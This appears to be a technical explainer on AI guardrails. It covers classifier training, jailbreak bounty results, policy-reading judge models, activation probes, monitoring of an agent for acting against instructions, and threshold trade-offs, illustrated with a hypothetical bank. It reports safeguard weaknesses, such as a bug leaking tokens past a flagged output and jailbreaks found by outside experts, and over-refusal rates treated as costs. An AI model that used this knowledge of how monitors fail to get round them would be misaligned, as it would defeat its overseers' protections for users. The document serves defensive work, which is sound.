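
Astroware adopted Anthropic's idea of generating training data from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described guard models against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get it to answer nearly all dangerous questions in some field, such as how to make chemical weapons. A person without training would need many correct answers in a row to build such a weapon, so the researchers cared more about stopping these methods than about blocking every harmful answer.

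Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. It describes restricted content, such as buying, purifying or producing restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as common medications, the properties of household chemicals and school chemistry. For the chemical-weapons classifier, the permitted content also includes phishing scams and fake identity documents. Anthropic doesn't approve of those, but this classifier is meant to detect only chemical-weapons content.

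The rules become training data in several steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to decline harmful requests, writes questions for every rule in both halves.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another prompted model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the form of known attacks.
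4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless questions and answers from outside contractors, to keep false alarms down.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without data generated from the permitted half, and including it improved robustness against attacks by over 40%. They set thresholds to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay below that limit, so it misses more attacks.

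Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier is a language model that reads the user's whole message and gives its verdict in the next word, much like Llama Guard. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the software stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. During training, the output classifier has to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer is harmful:

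loss = λ × (next-word loss) + the sum over all tokens t of BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, p_t is the classifier's prediction after token t, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. The first term maintains the model's ability to do ordinary next-word prediction, and λ sets that term's weight. Because every partial answer gets the label of the whole, the classifier learns to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 is trained with marked turning points, so it instead learns to detect when harm has begun.

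The software does not resume an answer it has stopped, so the highest token score so far determines whether the answer is blocked. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token per answer provides feedback. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on each token's score and gradually shift to the highest score so far over the first three quarters of training.

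Anthropic tested two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 took an active part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. On a sample of their prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it impractical to sell.

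The test also revealed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a complete success until the researchers found that a programming error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Deployers should test the software that acts on the classifier's results as well as the classifier itself.

The second system covered only chemical weapons. Its classifiers were based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used more training data and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic has since lowered both the refusal rate and the running cost with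 a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++.

The prototype faced thousands of hours of human attacks, but it was the second system that had low costs. Some evidence suggests that one system can both resist attacks and keep costs low. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, it stopped more of the earlier attacks and raised refusals to only about 1.74%. However, the attackers had not targeted that version.

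The average of 0.38 points also hides the effect on chemists, who will notice a guardrail that most customers never will. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions from another chatbot's users, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself declined. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry exam questions. These classifiers covered a single narrow topic, and a deployer who adds ten more can't assume that the total will stay near 0.38 points.

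### A policy change means new examples and retraining

The bank would still have to keep its guard model up to date. Such a classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, so any change to the policy requires retraining, as OpenAI notes.

Some guard models receive part of the policy with each request. Llama Guard's prompt, for example, includes its category guidelines. But replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised the model's score on OpenAI's test set only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. The two policies overlap substantially, so this test couldn't show a very large effect, but it suggests that Llama Guard learned the line between harmful and harmless content mostly from its training. YuFeng-XGuard's prompt contains only the names of its built-in categories, whose definitions the model learned from data.

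A harmful-content classifier used as it is may not match a bank's rules. YuFeng-XGuard has a finance category, which covers unlicensed, speculative or high-risk advice that could lose someone a lot of money. If a bank bans all investment advice, including the cautious kind, the model may let through an answer that recommends a government bond fund. The bank could lower the threshold for finance, since YuFeng-XGuard allows a separate one for each category. That would catch more answers that the model scores as slightly risky, but it wouldn't teach the model the bank's rule.

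A classifier can also learn a rule that nobody intended. Before Astroware added the matched pairs, nearly 98% of the harmful answers in HaloGuard 2.0's training data were harmful from the first word. The classifier could do well by judging only the question, and it mostly ignored the answer. When given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Astroware's policy already stated clearly that only the answer counts, so rewording it would not have helped. The company had to generate 106,043 new answers to correct the mistake.

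Suppose the bank now decides that its ban on investment advice also covers bets on elections. It has to define what counts, since explaining how a prediction market works is presumably fine. It then has to search the old examples for ones labelled "allowed" that the new rule forbids, because contradictory labels would make the classifier less reliable. It also needs new examples of both allowed and forbidden content. After retraining the classifier, the bank has to set new thresholds, since the scores may have shifted, and repeat the tests for threats, abuse and everything else the classifier already handled.

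That last step matters because training on new examples can make a classifier worse. In an earlier round of corrections, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of their guard on the new answers alone, and its average F1 fell from 72.8% to 69.1%. Training from scratch on the old and new data together gave 70.7%. Averaging the weights of the old model and the corrected copy worked. Calvi and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with Shieldstral. Training it on generated examples of finely divided categories raised its F1 on such categories from 61.1% to 84.4%, but lowered its score on an older test by 1.4 points. Merging several versions of the model recovered most of that loss.

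The computing is cheap. HaloGuard 2.0's two rounds of training took less than six hours on two GPUs, which a company can rent for that long for well under $100. Labour and testing cost more. Generating examples from written rules saves some labour, and Sharma and colleagues say it let them adapt their classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses, without collecting data by hand. Anthropic still had to retrain its biology guardrail in August 2026 to change what it blocked.

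Several of the new guard models, including NVIDIA's and the larger YuFeng-XGuard, can apply new rules without retraining because they accept extra rules with each request. In Alibaba's tests, YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 91% when enforcing new rules for an online shop, and 75% when widening or narrowing categories it was trained on. General-purpose models also did worse on the second test, so the lower score may reflect a harder test rather than difficulty overriding trained-in definitions.

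### When a trained classifier is the better choice

A dedicated classifier makes sense for a risk whose definition rarely changes, such as threats or abuse, if the deployer has tens of thousands of good labels. OpenAI suggests taking the time to train one when a complex risk calls for higher accuracy. The bank doesn't have to collect the labels itself, because the developers of open guard models already have.

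The other reason to train a classifier is heavy traffic. A guard model like Shieldstral classifies content with a single token, whereas a policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first. In Calvi and colleagues' text tests, both averaged an F1 of 84.9%, although gpt-oss-safeguard has nearly seven times as many parameters. On categories that neither had trained on, gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher, 94.1% to 91.3%. In some areas, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its slower model.

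The speed of the check matters little for the bank. HaloGuard 2.0 can check about 2,700 tokens a second on one GPU when it handles 64 answers at once. If the bank's assistant writes 10,000 answers a day of 300 tokens each, a fully loaded GPU could check them all in under 20 minutes. A service with a thousand times as many customers would keep about 13 GPUs busy around the clock, so a slower check would add significantly to its costs.

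A classifier for investment advice is harder to train. The bank has few labelled examples of such advice at first, and its lawyers may change the definition several times in the first year. Each change would make some of the existing labels wrong.

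## Writing the policy as text and having a model apply it

The bank can avoid this relabelling by using a model that reads the policy. It sends the model its written definition of investment advice with each message or answer that needs checking. If the lawyers change the definition, someone edits the text, and the next request includes the new version.

The method suits new risks because the bank needs no training examples to start. OpenAI also recommends it for harms that are still changing and for subjects too subtle for a small classifier. It has quickly become common. According to Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 accept a policy from the deployer. (ROOST is an organisation that shares open safety tools.)

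### Drafting one category

Suppose the bank decides that its assistant must not help with gambling, including bets on elections. "Don't help with gambling" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether the assistant may explain a charge from a casino. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of online notes on OpenAI's policy-reading model, suggests an instruction, definitions, lists of forbidden and allowed content, and four to six short examples. With an exception and an action added, the category could look like this:

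```
GAMBLING FACILITATION

INSTRUCTION
Judge the customer's latest message. Answer 1 if it breaks this
policy and 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Gambling: staking money on an uncertain event with a casino,
bookmaker, lottery or prediction market.
Facilitation: helping someone choose, place or fund a bet.

A message breaks the policy (1) if it asks which bet to make, how much to stake, which site to use, or how to open or pay into a betting account.

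ALLOWED (0)
- Asks what gambling or a prediction market is.
- Asks about a gambling payment already on the account.
- Asks about shares, bonds or funds (see INVESTMENT ADVICE).

EXCEPTION
Answer 0 if the customer wants to block gambling payments or find
help with problem gambling, even if she describes past bets. If she
also asks for help with a new bet, answer 1.

EXAMPLES
"Which site has the best odds on the election?" 1
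"Can I pay into my betting account by card?" 1
"A casino charged me twice. Can you cancel one?" 0
"How do prediction markets set their prices?" 0
"I've lost too much on football. Can you block betting sites?" 0

ACTION
If 1, send the fixed reply on gambling.
```

The definition names prediction markets because some customers, and perhaps some models, will treat them as investing. The list of allowed content keeps the model from flagging everything that mentions a casino, and the examples show similar wording in both allowed and prohibited content. The exception needs a limit because a customer can ask for a gambling block and a betting tip in the same message.

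The bank can leave the action out of the text it sends to the model, because the action is for the bank's software. The bank also needs a second version of the category for the assistant's answers, because a user may ask "What is a prediction market?" but an answer that recommends a betting site still breaks the policy.

The notes advise against soft words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggest sending ambiguous cases to a person. Deployers can also start from policies that other organisations have written and shared, which ROOST hosts as "policy packs". The packs vary in structure, so a deployer has to check that a pack fits its model. OpenAI contributed a set for teenagers, which includes a policy on age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls these policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt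 them.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works and how accurate it is

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. It uses 5.1 billion of them at a time and fits on a single high-end GPU. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion at a time.

OpenAI made both by further training its open gpt-oss models to label content according to a supplied policy. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal model that OpenAI trained on labelling tasks. OpenAI rewarded it for reaching the same judgements as human experts, which taught it to reason from the policy to a verdict.

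The model takes a policy and content, which can be a message, an answer or a whole conversation. It returns a verdict and its reasoning. Deployers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The reasoning helps developers see why a message was flagged, though it can contain invented statements.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and was marked correct on a text only if it gave the right label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. The original gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a good deal. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

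A score of 46% sounds terrible, but errors compound when every label has to be right. If a model makes ten independent judgements and each is right 92.6% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.926^10 ≈ 0.46

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text, so the following figures are only illustrative. The same score would correspond to 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, and 96% with twenty. Errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, which would make the accuracy per policy lower than these figures.

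The test is stricter than the bank needs if it only wants to decide whether to block a message, because a message that breaks two policies gets blocked even if the model notices only one. But false alarms add up across categories. If the bank has ten categories and each independently flags 2% of allowed messages by mistake, together they flag about 18%. On a day with 9,900 allowed messages, the bank would wrongly block about 1,800, compared with 198 for a single category.

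OpenAI says that a classifier trained on enough good labels can still be more accurate than a model applying a written policy, and that reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power.

Other developers have tried to keep the written policy but shorten the reasoning. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B reads a long policy and answers with a single token. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) trains a small model to reason in ten internal steps, without writing them out, and then name the clauses that the content violates. The model averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests with supplied policies and ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that reasons in writing.

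### Does an edit to the text change the verdict?

A policy-reading model has already learned a lot about harmful content before it sees the bank's policy. As Ponak points out, it can score well on a safety test because what it learned happens to match the rules, and then fail when a deployer's rules differ. The bank would therefore learn more by testing an unusual part of its policy, such as the permission to explain prediction markets, than by testing casino tips, which most models already treat with caution.

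Alibaba's two tests of *YuFeng-XGuard*, with new rules for an online shop and with widened or narrowed categories, also covered other models:

| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
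| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |

With new rules, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the violations. With changed categories, it caught nearly every violation, but almost half of its flags were wrong. If about half of the test cases broke the changed policy, a model that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 50%. In these tests, editing the policy text was often not enough to make the model apply the new policy correctly. Alibaba designed the tests and also makes the Qwen models, so the ranking warrants some caution.

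Written reasoning helped Qwen3-8B a great deal, but it doesn't always improve results. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) tests NVIDIA's guard model with custom policies. Reasoning raised the model's F1 from 72% to 83% in a scenario about games, lowered it from 86% to 73% in one about film, and barely changed it for finance policies (84% without reasoning, 85% with it).

Developers now train models specifically to follow edits to a policy. For YuFeng-XGuard, a language model wrote new rules for existing texts. Some of these rules kept the original verdict and others reversed it. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar method for the actions of AI agents, which changes a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy while keeping the record of what the agent did fixed. A model trained on such examples can't do well by memorising which content is bad.

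The same problem affects images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models on 265 images, each paired with about seven or eight policy prompts, and finds that existing models perform poorly when the policy shifts. A small model trained for the task did better. Its training relied on pairs of policies, one that blocks an image and one that allows it.

### Rules, exceptions and unfamiliar terms in SafePyramid

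A bank's policy contains many rules, some of which modify others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such policies. It used 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice, with three policies written for each. The model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

In one conversation, a startup founder asks a chatbot how to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The simplest policy for this conversation has 17 rules, and the chatbot's answers break six of them. Others are distractions, such as a rule against giving instructions for collecting voice recordings from public websites, a related subject that never comes up.

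The three policies differ in difficulty:

1. At the first level, the model can judge each rule on its own. A policy has 16 rules on average.
2. The second level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. The average rises to 29 rules.
3. The third level rewrites the policy in an invented framework with its own concepts and terms, which the model has to learn from the text. The average is 33 rules.

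Language models wrote the conversations and policies. For each policy, the three models that hadn't written it voted on the correct labels, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of them. These are the shares of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules:

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
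| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues take the drop from the first to the second column as evidence that exceptions and conditions are hard. But for GPT-5.5, the longer policies could account for nearly all of the drop. A model that judged each rule independently with 96.3% accuracy would get a whole policy right about 55% of the time with 16 rules and 34% with 29, which is very close to GPT-5.5's results.

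Length can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell so far. By the same reasoning, its score on separate rules predicts about 18% in the second column, but it got 2%. It recovered to 42% when the researchers sent one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that bear on that rule. So it can apply an exception reasonably well once someone has worked out which rule the exception belongs to. Sending the rules separately takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one.

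The invented frameworks were hard for every model. They also resemble the bank's situation less, since its lawyers use ordinary legal and financial terms. A policy that gives common words a special meaning might cause some of the same difficulty.

The errors are useful to anyone drafting a policy. With separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. With exceptions, they often applied one because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. At the bank, a model might allow a request for a betting tip because the customer mentions that she once had a gambling block. The last sentence of the gambling category's exception is meant to prevent this.

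More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with complicated policies. On a looser score that tolerates a few wrong rules, its highest effort setting beat its lowest by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on policies with invented frameworks. The setting made little difference on policies made up of separate rules. GPT-5.5 declined to judge 7.9% of the cases, and the researchers left those cases out of its scores. A deployer has to decide whether to block a message when the judge returns no verdict.

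Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so nobody knows whether trained staff would do much better with 29 interacting rules. Models released since June 2026 would probably score higher, but putting many rules in one request will still lower their scores as long as they make any errors.

### Choosing the wording under a limit on misses

Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's verdicts, so the bank might want to compare several wordings. Jawad and colleagues describe a way to automate this comparison while guaranteeing a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses. The deployer sets the limit, and the software looks among the prompts that meet it for the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

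Their simpler method, CPS, has four steps:

1. A program uses training examples to write 20 candidate prompts.
2. The judge, an ordinary language model, applies each candidate to a separate set of labelled attacks. From the number of misses, a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the candidate's true miss rate.
3. The software discards every candidate whose upper limit is above the deployer's.
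4. From the rest, it picks the prompt that passes the most harmless requests.

The formula has to allow for luck, because the best of 20 prompts may have scored well only because the attacks it was tested on were easy. Suppose the bank has 200 labelled attacks, wants a prompt that misses at most 10% of attacks, and accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee is wrong. Dividing that chance among the 20 prompts leaves 0.5% for each. A prompt then qualifies only if it misses nine or fewer of the 200 attacks, or 4.5%. If the bank had tested only one prompt, it could have accepted up to 14 misses.

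CPS ended up with no prompt in four of 12 tests on prompt injection, while the second method, CRISP, produced one every time. CRISP guides further rewriting with only limited information about the test results, so that the prompts don't become tailored to the test set.

The limits on missed attacks held on fresh examples in every test where a prompt qualified, but meeting them could mean blocking more harmless requests. On one set of attacks hidden in documents, GPT-5.4 mini, acting as the judge, missed 38% of attacks and passed 93% of harmless requests with the original prompt. With CRISP's prompt and a 10% limit, it missed 1% of attacks but passed only 78% of harmless requests. With a 30% limit, it missed 18% and passed 89%. On an easier set, CRISP's prompts passed between 94% and 100% of harmless requests.

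The guarantee holds only if future requests come from the same distribution as the test examples and the judge always gives the same answer to the same input. It no longer holds if the mix of attacks or users shifts, the deployer switches to another judge model, or attackers adapt to the guardrail. The method covers a single yes-or-no policy and has been tried only on attacks and leaks of private information, so it can't yet handle the bank's ten categories.

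It also requires labelled examples, which a written policy was supposed to make unnecessary. With 20 candidates and a limit of 10%, even a prompt that misses nothing must be tested on at least 51 examples of forbidden content to qualify. That is still far fewer than the thousands needed to train a classifier.

### Upkeep of the text

When a model reads the policy as text, teams maintain a document instead of maintaining labels and retraining. According to OpenAI, even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

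One problem is that a policy's terms can be ambiguous. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) compares three definitions of "unsafe". Under the first, content is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit or dominant. The second requires the author to personally endorse or encourage harmful behaviour, and the third requires the text to contain practical instructions. A graphic news report could be unsafe under the first definition but not the other two. If the bank's policy forbids "unsafe gambling content" without defining "unsafe", the model may apply different definitions to different messages.

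Rules can also conflict. The gambling category lets the assistant explain how prediction markets set their prices, but the investment category might forbid any comment on why a price has moved. If a customer asks why the price of an election bet jumped overnight, the first category would allow an answer and the second would forbid it. In Cedar, Amazon's language for permission rules, a rule that forbids something always overrides one that permits it. Rules written in English have no built-in order of priority, so the bank has to write one down and check each new category against all the old ones.

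Every definition, example and exception makes the policy longer. The gambling category is roughly 300 tokens long. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy and about 10,000 as still workable. Ten categories of 500 tokens each would add 5,000 tokens to every request, or 50 million a day at 10,000 messages a day. The bank could send each category in a separate request, which would keep the texts short and probably make the verdicts more accurate. But if rules in two categories conflict, no single request would contain both, and the bank's software would have to decide which verdict to follow.

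## Arranging the checks and setting their thresholds

The bank can first screen every message with a check that uses little compute, and send only the messages it flags to the model that checks them against the ten policy texts. Most customers ask about balances, lost cards and opening hours, and the first check can clear those messages in milliseconds.

### Before, during and after the answer

Some checks must finish before the next step starts. The bank has to mask a card number before the model receives it, and apply the permission rule before the payment system cancels anything. Both checks are explicit rules, so they add almost no delay.

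A guard model takes longer, especially if it writes out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two guard models with 8 billion parameters. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, takes 792 milliseconds. RealGuard gives the verdict first and takes 57 milliseconds, with a slightly higher F1 on users' requests (82.8% against 81.0%). Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard model to reason internally instead of in words. It matched GuardReasoner's F1 and ran 12.9 times as fast.

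The bank can hide some of this delay by starting the assistant and the check together and holding the answer back until the check finishes. If the assistant needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first words, a 57-millisecond check adds no delay and a 792-millisecond check adds about 300 milliseconds. However, the bank pays to generate some answers that no customer will see. It can't run tool calls before the check finishes, because a cancelled payment is hard to undo.

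Other checks run while the model writes. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, OpenAI monitors internal activity for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If one appears, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the text resumes, so a false alarm at the first check causes only a short wait.

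The slowest checks can run after the user has the answer. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, after the answer is sent to avoid delays, and can still intervene if it finds a problem. The bank could check for off-topic answers this way, but not for answers that might contain another customer's data.

Reviews of whole accounts also come afterwards. With GPT-5.6, repeated requests for dangerous help may lead to a deeper automated review of the account, stricter blocking or a ban. OpenAI expects serious misuse in biology to take many requests, so it worries less about missing any single one.

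### What a second stage saves and what it misses

If every message goes through the first check and a share f goes on to the second, then

average cost = cost of first check + f × cost of second check

Suppose the first check costs 1 unit per request and flags 5% of traffic, and the second costs 100 units and runs only on flagged requests. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per request, compared with 100 for running the second check on everything.

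The saving can reduce recall, because the guardrail now stops a harmful message only if both checks flag it. If each catches 95% of harmful messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If both miss the same messages, recall stays at 95%.

The usual remedy is to lower the first check's threshold. If the first check then catches 99% of harmful messages, the pair catches about 94%. The first check might also flag 15% of traffic instead of 5%, which would raise the average cost to 16 units. Few customers would notice the extra flags, because the second check clears most of the false alarms.

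In another design, the first check labels a message harmful or harmless when its confidence is high, and passes the rest to a second check. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) applies this design to Chinese legal and compliance questions. Its first check is a simple classifier based on word statistics, and its second is a small language model on a specialised AI chip. In a live test of 130 messages, the first check handled 123 on its own, and the full system classified 129 correctly.

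However, the system took an average of 42 milliseconds per message, while the language model alone takes 22. The first check, intended to be fast, takes 39 milliseconds to split the Chinese text into words and compare it with stored examples. The design therefore saves time on the AI chip but makes users wait longer, so a deployer should measure both stages before combining them.

An error that the first check makes with high confidence is more dangerous than one it makes with low confidence, because the message never reaches the second check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) identifies this failure in designs like the three-stage pipeline it tests, which starts with ordinary classifiers. Chen's word-statistics classifier was about 95% accurate on the compliance questions but 53% accurate on a broader Chinese safety test. A bank can look for confident errors by sending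 a random sample of cleared messages to the second check.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running its model. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system adds only about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built it in three steps and had people attack it after each step.

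They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation because some answers look harmless without the question. It scores the user's message alone, then keeps scoring the message and answer together as the model writes. It resisted attacks better than the old pair but cost 50% more to run.

The second step put a smaller classifier, at about a third of the cost, in front of the larger one to read all traffic and pass on roughly 10% of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so the two-stage design contributed somewhat less than a factor of two. The first stage now made up about 77% of the remaining cost, and any further saving had to come from there.

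The third step replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

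Two changes to the training made the probe accurate enough. The first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't flag a whole answer. The second gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. If a harmful answer begins with a harmless paragraph, training no longer penalizes the probe for rating that paragraph as harmless.

In the finished system, the probe screens everything. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the software combines their raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

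When comparing classifiers, the researchers set the thresholds so that each flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They then ran the finished system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the next check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
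|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

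The cost saving is large and well supported, but the fall in refusals is less impressive. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the rebuilt version of the older design in the table. Anthropic instead compares it with the 0.38% measured for the first system in 2025, which gives a drop of 87%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

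The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious attacks. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none at that rate. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took considerable effort.

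A bank that uses a provider's model over the internet can't build a probe, because it has no access to the activations. If it runs an open model itself, it can build one, but it will need a new probe whenever it changes models.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning model

OpenAI's first stage selects content by topic rather than by harm. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall select everything on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then judges that content against a detailed policy. A student's question about viruses would therefore go to the second stage. The second stage has to judge more content as a result, but the first stage's task is easier, because a dangerous biology question is still about biology even if it sounds innocent.

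Safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of OpenAI's computing, which adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, which covers only one group of weapons. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns what users do. Its Safety Reasoner also checks images and video step by step while OpenAI's models generate them.

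With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the two stages together on difficult cases from real traffic, investigations and generated examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside biology test with a less favourable result. The largest model in the family refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The two tests used different prompts and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 94.8% rate may not hold for a deployer's own traffic.

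Some checks can't rely on a first stage that uses little compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, released in September, for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose a service gets one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, that adds 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. Employees who spend a minute reviewing each flag would need more than 180 hours to find the 900 harmful requests.

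A second check of the flagged traffic helps a great deal here. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones, 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain, so 63% of the final flags are correct. The second check runs on only about 1.1% of all traffic.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible numbers:

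| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low prevents 70 misses and adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 570 for each miss prevented. Lowering it from high to middle adds only about 45 false alarms per miss prevented. If a deployer considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the middle threshold is best. The low threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the high threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 10.

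Chen builds this judgement into the software, which picks the threshold with the fewest errors, giving false alarms extra weight, and rejects any setting whose average delay exceeds a limit. Jawad and colleagues instead start with a limit on misses.

A deployer can also start from a limit on false alarms, as Anthropic does. To flag 0.1% of harmless messages, the bank could score 10,000 allowed messages from its own traffic and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because this estimate rests on only ten messages, the true rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.17%. The bank would also have to repeat this after any update to the guard model.

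### The safety margin

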